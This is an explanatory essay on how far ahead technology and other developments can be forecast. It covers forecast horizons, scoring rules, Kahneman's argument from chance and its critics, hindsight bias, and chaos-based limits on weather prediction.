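# How far ahead the course of advanced technology can be forecast

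## What a forecast horizon is and how it is measured

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines and methods will exist, when they will arrive, and what they will cost or be able to do. Companies do it before they build factories, and governments do it before they write energy plans or arms-control treaties. Many of these forecasts cover decades, but there are reasons to doubt that anyone can predict that far ahead. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for example, argued that twentieth-century history depended on accidents as small as the sex of a few embryos. A technology forecast should therefore be judged by how many years ahead it is more accurate than a simple guess.

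How far ahead someone can forecast depends on what they are forecasting. It may be a single event, such as a fusion power station selling electricity to a public grid before 2045. It may be a date, such as the station opening in 2038. It may be a trend, such as the price of solar panels continuing to fall at about its past yearly rate. Or it may be a range of outcomes, such as a 90% probability that a solar panel in 2040 will cost between a fifth and two thirds of today's price. People switch between these kinds of forecast without noticing, which matters because success with one doesn't guarantee success with another. A forecaster can be right about the price of solar panels and have no idea who will make them, or be right that fusion will come but wrong by thirty years about when. A forecaster can also make a range more likely to be right simply by widening it.

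Nobody can check a forecast unless its wording is precise. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that vagueness makes many historical long-range forecasts hard to assess, and that even a precise one can become uncheckable if the information needed to judge it is missing or untrustworthy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors apply a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Fusion will transform energy" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "transform" means. Even a precise forecast can't be checked until its outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* could report outcomes for only 38 of the 172 questions in its tournament on existential risk. All 38 were short-term questions, on subjects such as renewable energy, carbon capture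 and AI benchmarks.

### Beating a baseline

A forecast horizon is how far ahead a kind of forecast remains more accurate than a baseline. The baseline is a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, the trend will continue, or events will happen at their base rate, which is how often such events happen in comparable cases. In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) define the horizon more generally. They measure how good a forecast is at each distance into the future and find the point where its quality drops below a set threshold. The threshold can be the accuracy a decision requires or the performance of a simple statistical model.

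With a baseline as the threshold, a common measure of skill at h years ahead is

skill(h) = 1 − (forecaster's average error at h ÷ baseline's average error at h)

Skill is positive when the forecaster does better than the benchmark and zero when they do equally well. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a paper on air pollution, defines the horizon as the largest h at which skill against the "no change" rule is above zero. Some forecasters, as in *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021), use "forecasting horizon" for what is better called the lead time, the interval between making a forecast and the date it is about. The lead time can be longer than the horizon, as when someone forecasts thirty years ahead but has skill for only the first two.

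Meteorologists have measured forecast horizons with particular care. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) compared a year of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with climatology, the spread of weather in past records. Forecasts of the weather at one place and one moment were more accurate than climatology for 16 to 23 days. The same system's forecasts of averages over larger areas and longer periods kept their advantage considerably longer, so the horizon depended on what was being forecast. The paper also cites earlier results for two large weather patterns. In 2013 the Centre could predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of wind and rain in the tropics, about 27 days ahead, but the North Atlantic Oscillation, which shapes European weather, only about 13 days ahead. The horizon for the tropical pattern had lengthened by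 roughly a day a year since 2004.

How quickly human forecasts lose accuracy depends just as much on the subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that error grew 2.5 times faster with time for forecasts of changes to national borders than for forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons. A forecast horizon for experts is therefore meaningful only for a specified subject.

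Economic forecasts have short horizons. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) tested the average forecasts of professionals surveyed by Consensus Economics for the G7 countries and the euro area. It tested each lead time in turn until the forecasts no longer held information beyond the variable's long-run mean, and took the last lead time that passed as the horizon. On the more reliable of its two tests, the median horizon across countries was two quarters for growth in gross domestic product and three for consumer-price inflation. The extra quarter for inflation is largely due to the survey asking for year-on-year rates, since a year-on-year rate for next spring includes months whose prices are already known.

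When Breitung and Knüppel put back the Japanese data they had left out because of large changes in value-added tax, the horizon for Japanese inflation jumped to at least six quarters. Governments announce such changes well in advance, so forecasters could know about them before they affected prices. Technology forecasters can similarly know about factories under construction and products in late trials, so forecasting these correctly does not necessarily show an ability to forecast far ahead.

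The choice of baseline can determine the result regardless of the forecasts. The long-run mean is the natural baseline for a quantity that fluctuates around a steady level, but Breitung and Knüppel prefer "no change" for one that wanders. If forecasts of a wandering quantity are compared with its long-run mean, measured predictability approaches perfection as the record lengthens, whatever the forecasts contain. Many measures of technology are like this. A prediction in 2000 that the computers of 2010 would be faster than the average computer of the previous fifty years was correct but uninformative. Where speed or price has moved in one direction for decades, a continuation of that trend is the better baseline.

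A single number also doesn't show how accuracy changes with lead time. Accuracy usually falls as lead time grows, but Petchey and colleagues point to forecasts of extinction risk that are fairly certain for the near and far future and uncertain in between. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting every lead time at which a forecast is informative enough to be worth the effort, rather than a single cut-off. Technology forecasts may well have similar gaps. It could be easier to predict that a cheap technology will have replaced an expensive one in thirty years than to predict how far the replacement will have gone in ten.

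Data are also scarce. In one of Breitung and Knüppel's simulations, their tests identified the true horizon about 60% of the time with 50 pairs of forecast and outcome, and about 80% of the time with 100. They warn that the method tends to underestimate the horizon when predictive power is real but weak. A set of 50 comparable technology forecasts, all made 25 years before the outcome, would be very unusual. A finding that forecasters did no better than the baseline will therefore often mean that there were too few cases to tell.

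### Scoring probabilities

Most careful forecasts of events are probabilities, and they are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast therefore scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and because of the squaring, a confident wrong forecast scores much worse than a cautious wrong one. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

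A score of 0.25 is far too easy a pass mark for rare events. Suppose that ten of 100 laboratory technologies will be on sale in twenty years. A forecaster who gives every one of them a 0% chance scores 0.10 on average, and one who gives each the base rate of 10% scores 0.09. A forecaster therefore has to score below 0.09 to show any skill. This standard is slightly unfair, because nobody knows the base rate for the next twenty years in advance.

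Now suppose that a forecaster sorts the hundred into 20 promising technologies, at 40% each, and 80 unpromising ones, at 2.5% each, and that eight of the promising and two of the unpromising succeed. Her score is 0.0675. She has perfect calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of the things to which she gave 40%, 40% happened. But the person who said 10% every time has perfect calibration too. What she has and he lacks is resolution, the skill of giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Tetlock and colleagues use a standard identity that separates the parts:

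Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, so it is 0.09 here for every forecaster. Calibration error is zero for both, so they differ only in resolution, which is 0.0225 for her and zero for him.

The identity also describes what happens at the horizon. As the lead time grows, honest forecasters know less about which technologies will succeed, so they move their probabilities towards the base rate. They can stay perfectly calibrated while their resolution shrinks, until their forecasts match the baseline. The economic survey shows a similar pattern. Its forecasts of American inflation made in 2016 settle at about 2.3% for the longer lead times, almost exactly the mean of 2.27% over the period that Breitung and Knüppel studied.

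Another common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The forecaster with the hundred technologies gets 0.83. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it shows how well she sorts events but not whether her probabilities are accurate. If she had said 90% and 50% instead of 40% and 2.5%, her AUC would still be 0.83, but her Brier score would be 0.298, worse than if she had said 50% every time.

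Petchey and colleagues add that people tend to read AUC scores as better than they are, because the scale in practice starts at 0.5. Easy questions also raise the scores. Predicting that Norway will not build nuclear weapons takes no expertise, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* that a test made up of questions like that pushes everybody's AUC towards 1.

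Forecasts that give ranges or dates need a score that covers a whole spread of possibilities. Buizza and Leutbecher use the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect applies the Brier score at every possible threshold (will the price be below 10 cents? below 11?) and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. In their example, a narrow forecast close to the truth scores 0.3, a vaguer one further off scores 3.8, and climatology, the baseline, scores 7.4. Stretching a range to cover everything doesn't help the forecaster, because the baseline is already roughly that wide.

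### Risk that builds up over time

Long-range questions often ask whether something will happen by a certain year, and the probability then has to grow with the length of the window. If an event has probability p each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T, and so the chance that the event happens at least once is

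1 − (1 − p)^T

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over 100 years. Some people mistakenly add the yearly figures and get 100%, or average them and get 1%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the years are independent. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is either 2% or zero, and everyone thinks the two equally likely. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but over the century it is only about 43%, because each year without the event is some evidence that the yearly risk is zero.

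The formula also shows why the date of an event is much harder to forecast than whether it will happen within a given period. If the chance is again a steady 1% a year, a forecaster who knows that figure exactly can say that the event will more likely than not happen within a century, and she will be well calibrated. But she can say little about which year it will happen, because the middle half of the probability runs from about year 29 to about year 138.

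### Skeptics and meliorists

Tetlock divides opinion on how far ahead human affairs can be forecast into two camps, radical skeptics and moderate meliorists. Radical skeptics think long-range forecasting is futile. They argue that complex societies are so sensitive to tiny events that history keeps changing course, that nobody can detect those events in time, and that nobody can tell afterwards whether history will return to its earlier course or move further from it. They attribute a forecaster's success over decades to luck. Moderate meliorists think societies are less fragile. They expect some topics to be predictable because stabilising forces pull outcomes back, and they think the shocks that end such stability are themselves partly foreseeable. They expect results to vary with the topic, the period and the forecaster's skill, but even they are not very hopeful. Both camps can explain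 away awkward evidence, the skeptics by calling the questions easy and the meliorists by blaming the choice of topic or forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues would therefore like each side to commit to predictions beforehand. A skeptic might bet, for instance, that expertise adds nothing to accuracy beyond five years, and say how far a different result would change his mind.

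## Kahneman's argument from chance and its counterfactual

Arguments against long-range forecasting often start from a small accident with large effects, and Kahneman chose an extreme one. Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), goes back to the moments just before the conception of Adolf Hitler, Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong, when each embryo had an even chance of being female. He needs only a paragraph to get from there to the claim that these conceptions make "a joke of the idea that long-term developments are predictable". In steps, with the premises he leaves unstated marked as such, the argument runs:

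1. Hitler, Stalin and Mao had so much influence that the twentieth century would have been very different without them.
2. Just before each conception, there was an even chance that the embryo would be female.
3. A woman could not have risen to power in any of their places (unstated).
4. There was therefore one chance in eight of a twentieth century without any of the three men.
5. The course of the century therefore depended on luck.
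6. Nobody could have known beforehand how the luck would fall (unstated).
7. Conclusion: long-term developments are not predictable.

Few people would dispute the unstated premises. On the point about women, Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, explains in an essay quoted by the investment firm Marcellus that each man came to power with a political movement that would never have accepted a female leader. Three steps need more scrutiny: the arithmetic, the claim that the century would have been very different, and the inference from luck to unpredictability.

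### The arithmetic

If each embryo has an even chance of being female, the chance that all three are female and none of the men exists is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is the figure Kahneman quotes. The chance that all three are male is also 1/8, so the chance that at least one of the men is missing is 7/8, the figure Gardner quotes. Gardner's figure is more relevant if the absence of any one of them would have been enough to change the century. Slightly more than half of babies are boys, but assuming a 51% chance of a boy only lowers the chance that none of the three men exists from 12.5% to 11.8%.

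The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011), accepts the even chances but thinks Kahneman greatly understates the role of luck. Roughly 300 million sperm compete at each conception, and about half would produce a boy. If another of the boy-producing sperm had reached the egg, the Hitlers would still have had a son called Adolf, but he would have been a different person, who might have differed from the dictator as much as a brother would. Caplan puts the chance of a century without any of the three actual men at (1 − 1/299,999,999)³, or about 99.999999%. On the same assumptions, the chance of getting all three is about 4 in 10²⁶.

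Caplan adds that Kahneman's simpler calculation might work for a hereditary monarchy, where any son would have inherited the throne and might have been just as cruel. But Hitler, Stalin and Mao all came from humble families and took dangerous routes to power, and Caplan thinks it extremely unlikely that a brother would have risen in the same way.

Gardner also lowers the odds by following the embryos after conception. If a third of fertilised eggs fail to implant in the womb, the chance that all three men are born male drops from 12.5% to 3.7%. If one pregnancy in ten then fails, it drops to about 2.6%, and if a quarter of infants die in their first year, to 1.1%. Including childhood diseases and accidents with horses would lower it further.

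But these numbers shrink easily, which is a reason to distrust them. Every added detail makes a history less probable, so any history described in full detail, even a peaceful and boring one, has a probability close to zero. One reader of Caplan's post compared him to a poker player who loses to a particular straight and complains about the long odds against those exact cards, although his chance of losing the hand was close to even.

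### How broadly to describe the outcome

The poker player should care about losing, and most people who worry about the twentieth century care more about mass murder and war than about who the murderers were. Bloomberg's *Wherein I Correct Nobel Laureate Daniel Kahneman's Math* (2014) objects that Kahneman counts only the three future tyrants whom chance made male. Chance presumably also made other potential tyrants female, and nobody has heard of them. If all the conceptions of the nineteenth century happened again, some of the actual tyrants would disappear and some of the missing ones would appear, but the expected number would stay about the same.

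A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that dictators as destructive as these three arise somewhere in the world at an average rate of λ per century, each independently of the others. The chance of a century with none is then

e^(−λ)

If λ is 3, the chance of no such dictator is about 5%, so at least one is 95% likely, even though nobody can say who he will be. If λ is 1, the chance of none is 37%. One century is too little evidence to tell which rate is right. The chance of three or more such dictators in a century is 58% if λ is 3 and 8% if λ is 1, and neither is low enough to rule out either rate.

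The independence assumption is doubtful too. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, traces both Hitler's rise and the Russian Revolution to the First World War, and notes that the revolution had a lasting influence in China. The three dictators' careers therefore had a common cause, even though their conceptions were independent. If dictators cluster like this, centuries with none and centuries with several are both more likely than the formula implies for the same average rate.

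The probability of "what happened" therefore depends on how someone describes it:

| Description of the outcome | Chance beforehand | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The same egg and sperm for all three men | About 4 in 10²⁶ | 300 million equally likely sperm per egg |
| All three embryos male | 1/8 | Even chances |
| At least one of the three embryos male | 7/8 | Even chances |
| At least one equally destructive dictator somewhere | 95% | Average of three per century, arising independently |

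A forecaster in 1880 who predicted that some dictator would kill millions of people during the next century could have been well calibrated. But her forecast would have been of little use to a family deciding whether to move to Berlin or Buenos Aires, since it gives neither a place nor a date. Kahneman says nobody could argue that history would have been "roughly the same" without the three men, but he doesn't say how similar it would have to be to count. He is certainly right if the histories are compared in enough detail, but he may well be wrong if the comparison is very broad, such as whether the century would contain large wars.

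### What makes a counterfactual credible

The premise that the century would have been very different is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. Nobody can rerun the century to check it. But historians need such claims because, as Lebow points out, anyone who says that x caused y assumes that y would not have happened without x. He thinks evidence can sometimes prove a counterfactual false but can never prove it true.

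Tetlock and Belkin (2020, first published 1996) proposed criteria for judging whether a counterfactual is plausible, and Lebow has developed his own for historical cases. To assess Kahneman's example, we can ask how much of history it changes, whether he states a causal link, and what would have taken the place of whatever it removes.

The sociologist Max Weber held that the most plausible counterfactuals make only minimal changes to history. Kahneman's example meets this standard very well, because a different sperm can reach an egg without any change to earlier events. By contrast, a Germany with no interest in nationalism in 1933 would require changing several decades of history. Kahneman's change is also not contrived, since everybody agrees that a conception could easily turn out differently.

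However, Hitler was conceived more than 44 years before he became chancellor, and a counterfactual generally becomes less convincing as the interval between the change and its supposed effects grows, because more can happen in between. Lebow suggests changes much closer to the events. Hitler could have died during his almost four years in the trenches of the First World War, or President Hindenburg could have used his emergency powers more responsibly and kept Hitler out of office.

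Kahneman's example is weaker on the causal link, because he never says how the absence of these men would have changed events. Lebow does state such a link in his account of the First World War. He argues that the war came from three largely independent chains of causes, which changed how leaders thought in Vienna, Berlin and, slightly earlier, Russia. If the Austrian and German changes had come as little as two years apart, Austria would have been less determined to destroy Serbia, or Germany might not have encouraged it. Lebow concludes that without a continental war in 1914, Europe would have had at least an even chance of developing peacefully over the following decade. Because he lays out these steps, a historian can dispute any of them, which isn't possible with a bare assertion that things would have been different.

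A counterfactual that depends on a long chain of events can be improbable even when each step is likely. If it needs five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of only 33%. Lebow made the point with a short story set in a world where Mozart lived to 65 and, as a result, neither the world wars nor the Holocaust took place. A character in the story imagines a history like the real one, and a critic dismisses it as statistically improbable.

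Kahneman partly avoids this problem by claiming only that history would have been different, not that it would have been peaceful, and it could have differed in a great many ways. Gardner accepts that we can't know whether it would have been better or worse. He writes that without Hitler there might have been no Second World War, or a shrewder Nazi dictator might have done even more harm.

The possibility of a shrewder Nazi raises the question of who would have replaced Hitler, which is the point Kahneman's critics press hardest. Several readers of Caplan's post argued that Germany produced Hitler rather than the other way round. One found it much easier to imagine Ernst Röhm, the leader of the Nazi stormtroopers, taking over than to imagine no war. Another suggested that if ruthlessness helps people win power, the winner will probably be ruthless whoever the candidates are. Caplan's point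 about brothers doesn't answer them, because it shows only that another son of the Hitler family would probably have remained obscure, and Hitler's replacement would have come from among his rivals.

When Lebow suggests that the war of 1914 might not have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, colleagues often object that Europe was so close to war that something else would have started it. He replies that hardly anything looked inevitable at the time. Many military authorities expected a European war, but many businessmen and diplomats thought that trade had made one irrational, and books arguing each view sold extremely well.

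The absence of each of the three men would also have had different effects. Stalin took over an existing one-party state, so without him some other Bolshevik would probably have led it, perhaps with fewer deaths. The Nazi party arguably owed more to Hitler than the Soviet state did to Stalin. Kahneman offers no evidence of how much one person matters, though cases in which leaders died suddenly in office give some. His example is therefore much better support for the claim that chance decided who ruled Germany than for the claim that it decided whether Germany would have a dictator or whether Europe would have another war.

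### Hindsight and coherent stories

Kahneman thinks luck matters a great deal in history, and that people believe history is predictable because they can explain the past too easily. Once they know how something turned out, they find a story that makes sense of it and then feel that it must have been predictable beforehand, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

The classic evidence comes from experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, which a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). One of the episodes he used was a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, which his readers were unlikely to know about. According to the essay *Hindsight bias*, five groups read the same account of the conflict, which had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate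 without one. Fischhoff told four of the groups that one of these outcomes had really happened, naming a different outcome to each, and told the fifth, the comparison group, nothing about the result. All five groups then estimated the probability they would have given each outcome in advance.

At least three of the four groups had therefore received false information. Fischhoff found that learning an outcome raised the probability people gave to it, regardless of whether the report was true or the outcome had been likely. It also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant. Most participants didn't notice the effect. Participants in a second experiment overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome, and those in a third overestimated what other people had actually known. Fischhoff called the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been more or less inevitable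 "creeping determinism", according to *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a PSNet summary for people who work on patient safety.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants in 2021 and found the bias. Seda and colleagues failed to reproduce Fischhoff's result in 2025 and concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so the failures are better evidence against the 1975 procedure than against the bias. They still make it unwise to rely on any one study for the size of the effect.

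Lebow and Richard Herrmann found something similar outside the laboratory when they interviewed American, Soviet and European officials who had helped to end the Cold War. Almost all believed that the war had to end when and how it did. But they also insisted that the events they had taken part in, such as arms control and German unification, could easily have gone differently without their skill and personal relationships. When the interviewers pointed out the contradiction, the officials struggled to resolve it.

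Hindsight bias weakens the case for inevitability, because feeling that an event had to happen is poor evidence that it had to. But the bias can't show that the outcome was luck, since an event that feels inevitable afterwards may also have been very likely beforehand. Hindsight also affects Kahneman's own example. He picked his three embryos out of hundreds of millions because he already knew what they would become.

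Kahneman also concluded, partly from his own mistakes, that high confidence mainly shows that somebody has built a coherent story in his mind. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he helped choose candidates for officer training by watching groups of them work through an obstacle course. He and his colleagues felt that they could see each man's character, but reports from the officer school showed that their forecasts were only slightly better than guesses. The day after hearing this, the team tested another group and felt just as sure as before. Kahneman named this the "illusion of validity".

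He found the same thing years later at a firm of investment advisers. Using yearly results for about 25 advisers over eight years, he ranked them each year and compared the rankings for every pair of years. If some were more skilful than others, the same people should have tended to come out on top. The 28 correlations averaged 0.01, which is practically zero, although the firm had been paying bonuses on these results. A forecaster's certainty about the technology of 2050 therefore gives other people little reason to believe her, though it isn't evidence that she is wrong either. Only comparing such forecasts with outcomes can show how accurate they are.

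### Objective ignorance

Ten years after *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman returned to the limits of prediction in *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book is mainly about unwanted variation in judgment, as when two doctors give the same patient different advice. Training and better procedures can reduce that variation, but they can't remove what *Noise* calls objective ignorance, which is everything a forecaster cannot know when making the forecast, however good her judgment. One example is the sex of an embryo that doesn't exist yet.

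Objective ignorance puts a ceiling on accuracy, and the Brier score shows where it is. If everything that anyone could know in advance gives an event a probability of p, then the best possible forecast is p, and its expected score is

p(1 − p)

For the sex of one embryo, p is 0.5 and the best expected score is 0.25. No amount of study would improve on it.

Even when accuracy has a ceiling, forecasts can still be much better than the base rate. Suppose nobody, however well informed, could have sorted the hundred laboratory technologies from the previous section better than the forecaster did. Her score would be the best possible, well short of perfect but still clearly better than the base rate's. Objective ignorance removes her advantage only when nothing anyone can know separates likely events from unlikely ones.

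*Noise* makes a narrow claim about the distant future. It says Tetlock's research suggests that "detailed long-term predictions about specific events are simply impossible", as quoted in an interview with Sunstein in ThinkAdvisor, a financial publication. Because the claim is limited to "detailed" predictions about "specific events", it rules out forecasting that a certain company will launch a certain product in 2045, but not forecasting an average price, a trend or a wide range.

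### The missing step from chance to a horizon

Kahneman's conclusion doesn't follow even if all his premises are true, because the premises don't establish how long accidents take to ruin a forecast. Mao, the youngest of the three men in Kahneman's example, was born in December 1893, so by the start of 1894 there was no longer any uncertainty about the sex of the three embryos. But a forecaster in 1894 was hardly better placed to predict the politics of the 1940s than one in 1870, because she had no way of knowing that these three children mattered.

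Taken literally, the example concerns forecasts made more than 44 years ahead, the time from Hitler's conception to his chancellorship, and has no bearing on a forecast made in 1925 about 1935. To cast doubt on shorter-range forecasts, a skeptic has to point to later accidents, and there are some good candidates. Hitler could have died in the trenches between 1914 and 1918, and a car accident in the summer of 1930 nearly killed him less than three years before he took office. Besides showing that such accidents could have happened, the skeptic needs to know how often accidents of this size do happen and how much they change the thing being forecast.

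Suppose each year carries an independent probability p of an accident large enough to make a forecast worthless. If p is 1%, the forecast has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. At 5% the figure is 13.5 years, and at 20% it is about three. Kahneman's argument shows that p is greater than zero, which is compatible with all of these horizons.

The real calculation is harder because the effects of many accidents fade with time instead of growing. An accident that ruins a forecast may also ruin the baseline, in which case the forecaster can keep her advantage. And p must differ between subjects, as it seems to between national borders and nuclear weapons.

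Averages can be predictable even when chance decides each case. A demographer can predict very accurately what share of a million births next year will be boys, though nobody can foresee the sex of one embryo. If each birth is an independent and roughly even chance, the standard deviation of that share is only 0.05 percentage points. One of Caplan's readers made the same argument with gases, whose pressure stays steady at a given temperature even though their molecules move at random.

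History isn't always like a gas. Individual differences average out when a result combines many small contributions and none dominates, but a dictator's decisions affect millions of people at once, so his peculiarities don't cancel out. Technology forecasts can involve either situation. The worldwide price of solar panels depends on many competing manufacturers, and one manufacturer's bad luck may hardly matter, but whether a particular government closes its nuclear power stations can depend on one election or a few ministers.

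Lebow accepts that single events are the hardest to predict, but he thinks the record for trends and broad patterns is arguably no better. Marx and his successors expected a socialist world, and people across the political spectrum expected education and economic growth to make religion fade. Lebow holds that social regularities last only while the conditions behind them do, and that people often destroy a regularity by learning about it. For example, investors who know that shares usually rise in January will buy in December. He concludes that radical skepticism is justified about all but the most short-term outcomes.

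These examples show that confident forecasts of trends can fail badly. But Lebow chose them because they failed, and he doesn't compare them with trends that continued or with a baseline. They are also forecasts about ideas and institutions, so they don't show whether forecasts of a machine's cost are as likely to fail.

The next chapter of Kahneman's own book describes a successful long-range forecast. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicts the price of Bordeaux wines from the average temperature during the growing season, the rain at harvest time and the rainfall of the previous winter. Kahneman reports that the formula gives accurate prices years and even decades ahead, with a correlation above 0.90 between predicted and actual prices. This is possible because the forecaster already knows the weather that made one vintage better than another. A forecast loses little accuracy over a long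 lead time when the main cause of the outcome has already happened and its effects last.

Elsewhere in the chapter on experts, Kahneman is much more moderate than his remark about a joke suggests. He accepts that short-term trends can be forecast and that pundits may have valuable insights into the near future. He expects little from their long-term forecasts, but admits that the line between the predictable and the unpredictable future is "yet to be drawn". That line is the forecast horizon, and his example of the three embryos does not show where it lies.

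### Kahneman's own forecast about AI

In 2021 Kahneman made a long-range forecast of his own. He told the *Guardian* that AI would clearly win against human intelligence and that it was "not even close", according to Futurism's *Nobel Winner*. He expected massive disruption and thought machines would certainly replace people in medical diagnosis. He also worried about what would happen to human leadership once an AI had demonstrably better business judgment than the people in charge.

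This is hard to reconcile with the claim that long-term developments are unpredictable, unless that claim is narrower than it seems. Kahneman may have thought that the progress of AI depends on so many people and companies that no single accident could stop it, whereas the Third Reich depended on one man. His forecast also leaves out most of the details that chance could change, such as the company, the method and the year. It would fail the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as winning and by when.

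His reason was that technology was developing very rapidly, "possibly exponentially", and that people used to a roughly linear world find exponential change almost impossible to grasp. If he was right about the growth, intuitive forecasts of AI will tend to be too low, and the error will grow with lead time. Suppose that some measure of performance starts at 1 and doubles every year. Someone who sees it rise to 2 in the first year and expects the same gain every year will predict 11 after ten years, when the true figure is 1,024. That error isn't due to chance, and a forecaster could avoid it if she knew the growth rate and how long the doubling would last.

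## Mathematical and philosophical arguments for a limit

Kahneman's example of the three embryos doesn't show how quickly small accidents spoil a forecast. Meteorologists have studied this since the 1960s using the mathematics of chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting states grow large. Card shuffling, economic models of competing technologies and an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper suggest other limits, though none of them rules out every kind of forecast.

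### Chaos

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting state always leads to the same future. Yet almost none of their solutions ever repeat, and Lorenz proved that such systems are generally unstable, meaning that nearly identical states grow apart. Because the system's values stay within fixed bounds, it must eventually come very close to an earlier state. If it were stable, the two states would stay close from then on, and the system would have to go on repeating its past. Since nobody can measure the present perfectly, Lorenz concluded that acceptable forecasts of the exact state in the distant future may well be impossible.

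In a chaotic system a small error grows roughly exponentially. If it grows at a rate λ, then after time t it equals the starting error multiplied by e^(λt). The forecast lasts until the error reaches the largest size its user can tolerate, so the horizon is

(1/λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ starting error)

Suppose that errors double every 1.5 days, which makes λ about 0.46 per day, and that the starting error is 1% of the tolerated size. The error reaches the tolerated size when it has grown a hundredfold, which takes about 10 days. If better instruments make the starting error ten times smaller, the forecast lasts only 5 days longer, or about 15 days. A 30-day forecast would need a starting error about 10,000 times smaller than the original.

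Real errors in the atmosphere probably double more slowly than that. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reports that large computer models of the atmosphere generally gave a doubling time of two to four days. Researchers found it by running a model twice from slightly different starting states and measuring how fast the runs drifted apart. They had to measure the rate because they couldn't deduce it from the proof that long-range forecasts must eventually fail. Lorenz (1982) likewise notes that the atmosphere's failure to repeat itself is enough to show that it is unstable, but not how far ahead the uncertainty becomes large. Kahneman's argument also supports a limit without showing how far ahead it lies.

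The formula implies that a forecaster could see as far ahead as she liked if she measured the present well enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may not allow even this. The Oxford physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that this simplification is the only source of error and that the model can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes part of the error, but what remains is in smaller features, where errors grow faster. Errors in a storm system double in about three days, errors in its clouds sooner, and errors in the eddies below the clouds sooner still. If each halving adds half as much time as the one before, the horizon can never exceed

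7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

Palmer, Döring and Seregin argue in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that Lorenz used the term "butterfly effect" for this fixed barrier, not for the milder sensitivity of his 1963 equations. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined computer forecasts of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggested that large-scale errors, rather than those at the smallest scales, may often limit such forecasts in practice.

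Even with a barrier, the horizon depends on what someone wants to forecast. In Lorenz's 1969 model it was about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The horizon also changes from week to week, because some states of the atmosphere are more stable than others. Palmer describes how forecasters check for this by running a set of forecasts, typically 50, from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is in a predictable phase. Meteorologists can therefore often tell in advance how far to trust a forecast, which no one can yet do for a technology forecast.

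### The two-week limit for weather

Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model and extrapolated from there. Later simulations moved the limit only slightly. In a 2019 study the paper cites, Zhang and colleagues found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days.

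Vonich and Hakim reported weather forecasting skill beyond 30 days. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that makes forecasts from patterns in decades of weather records instead of solving the equations of physics. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than forecasts from the ordinary starting states. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed measurably better than the ordinary ones for 33 days and met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns less than meteorologists have assumed.

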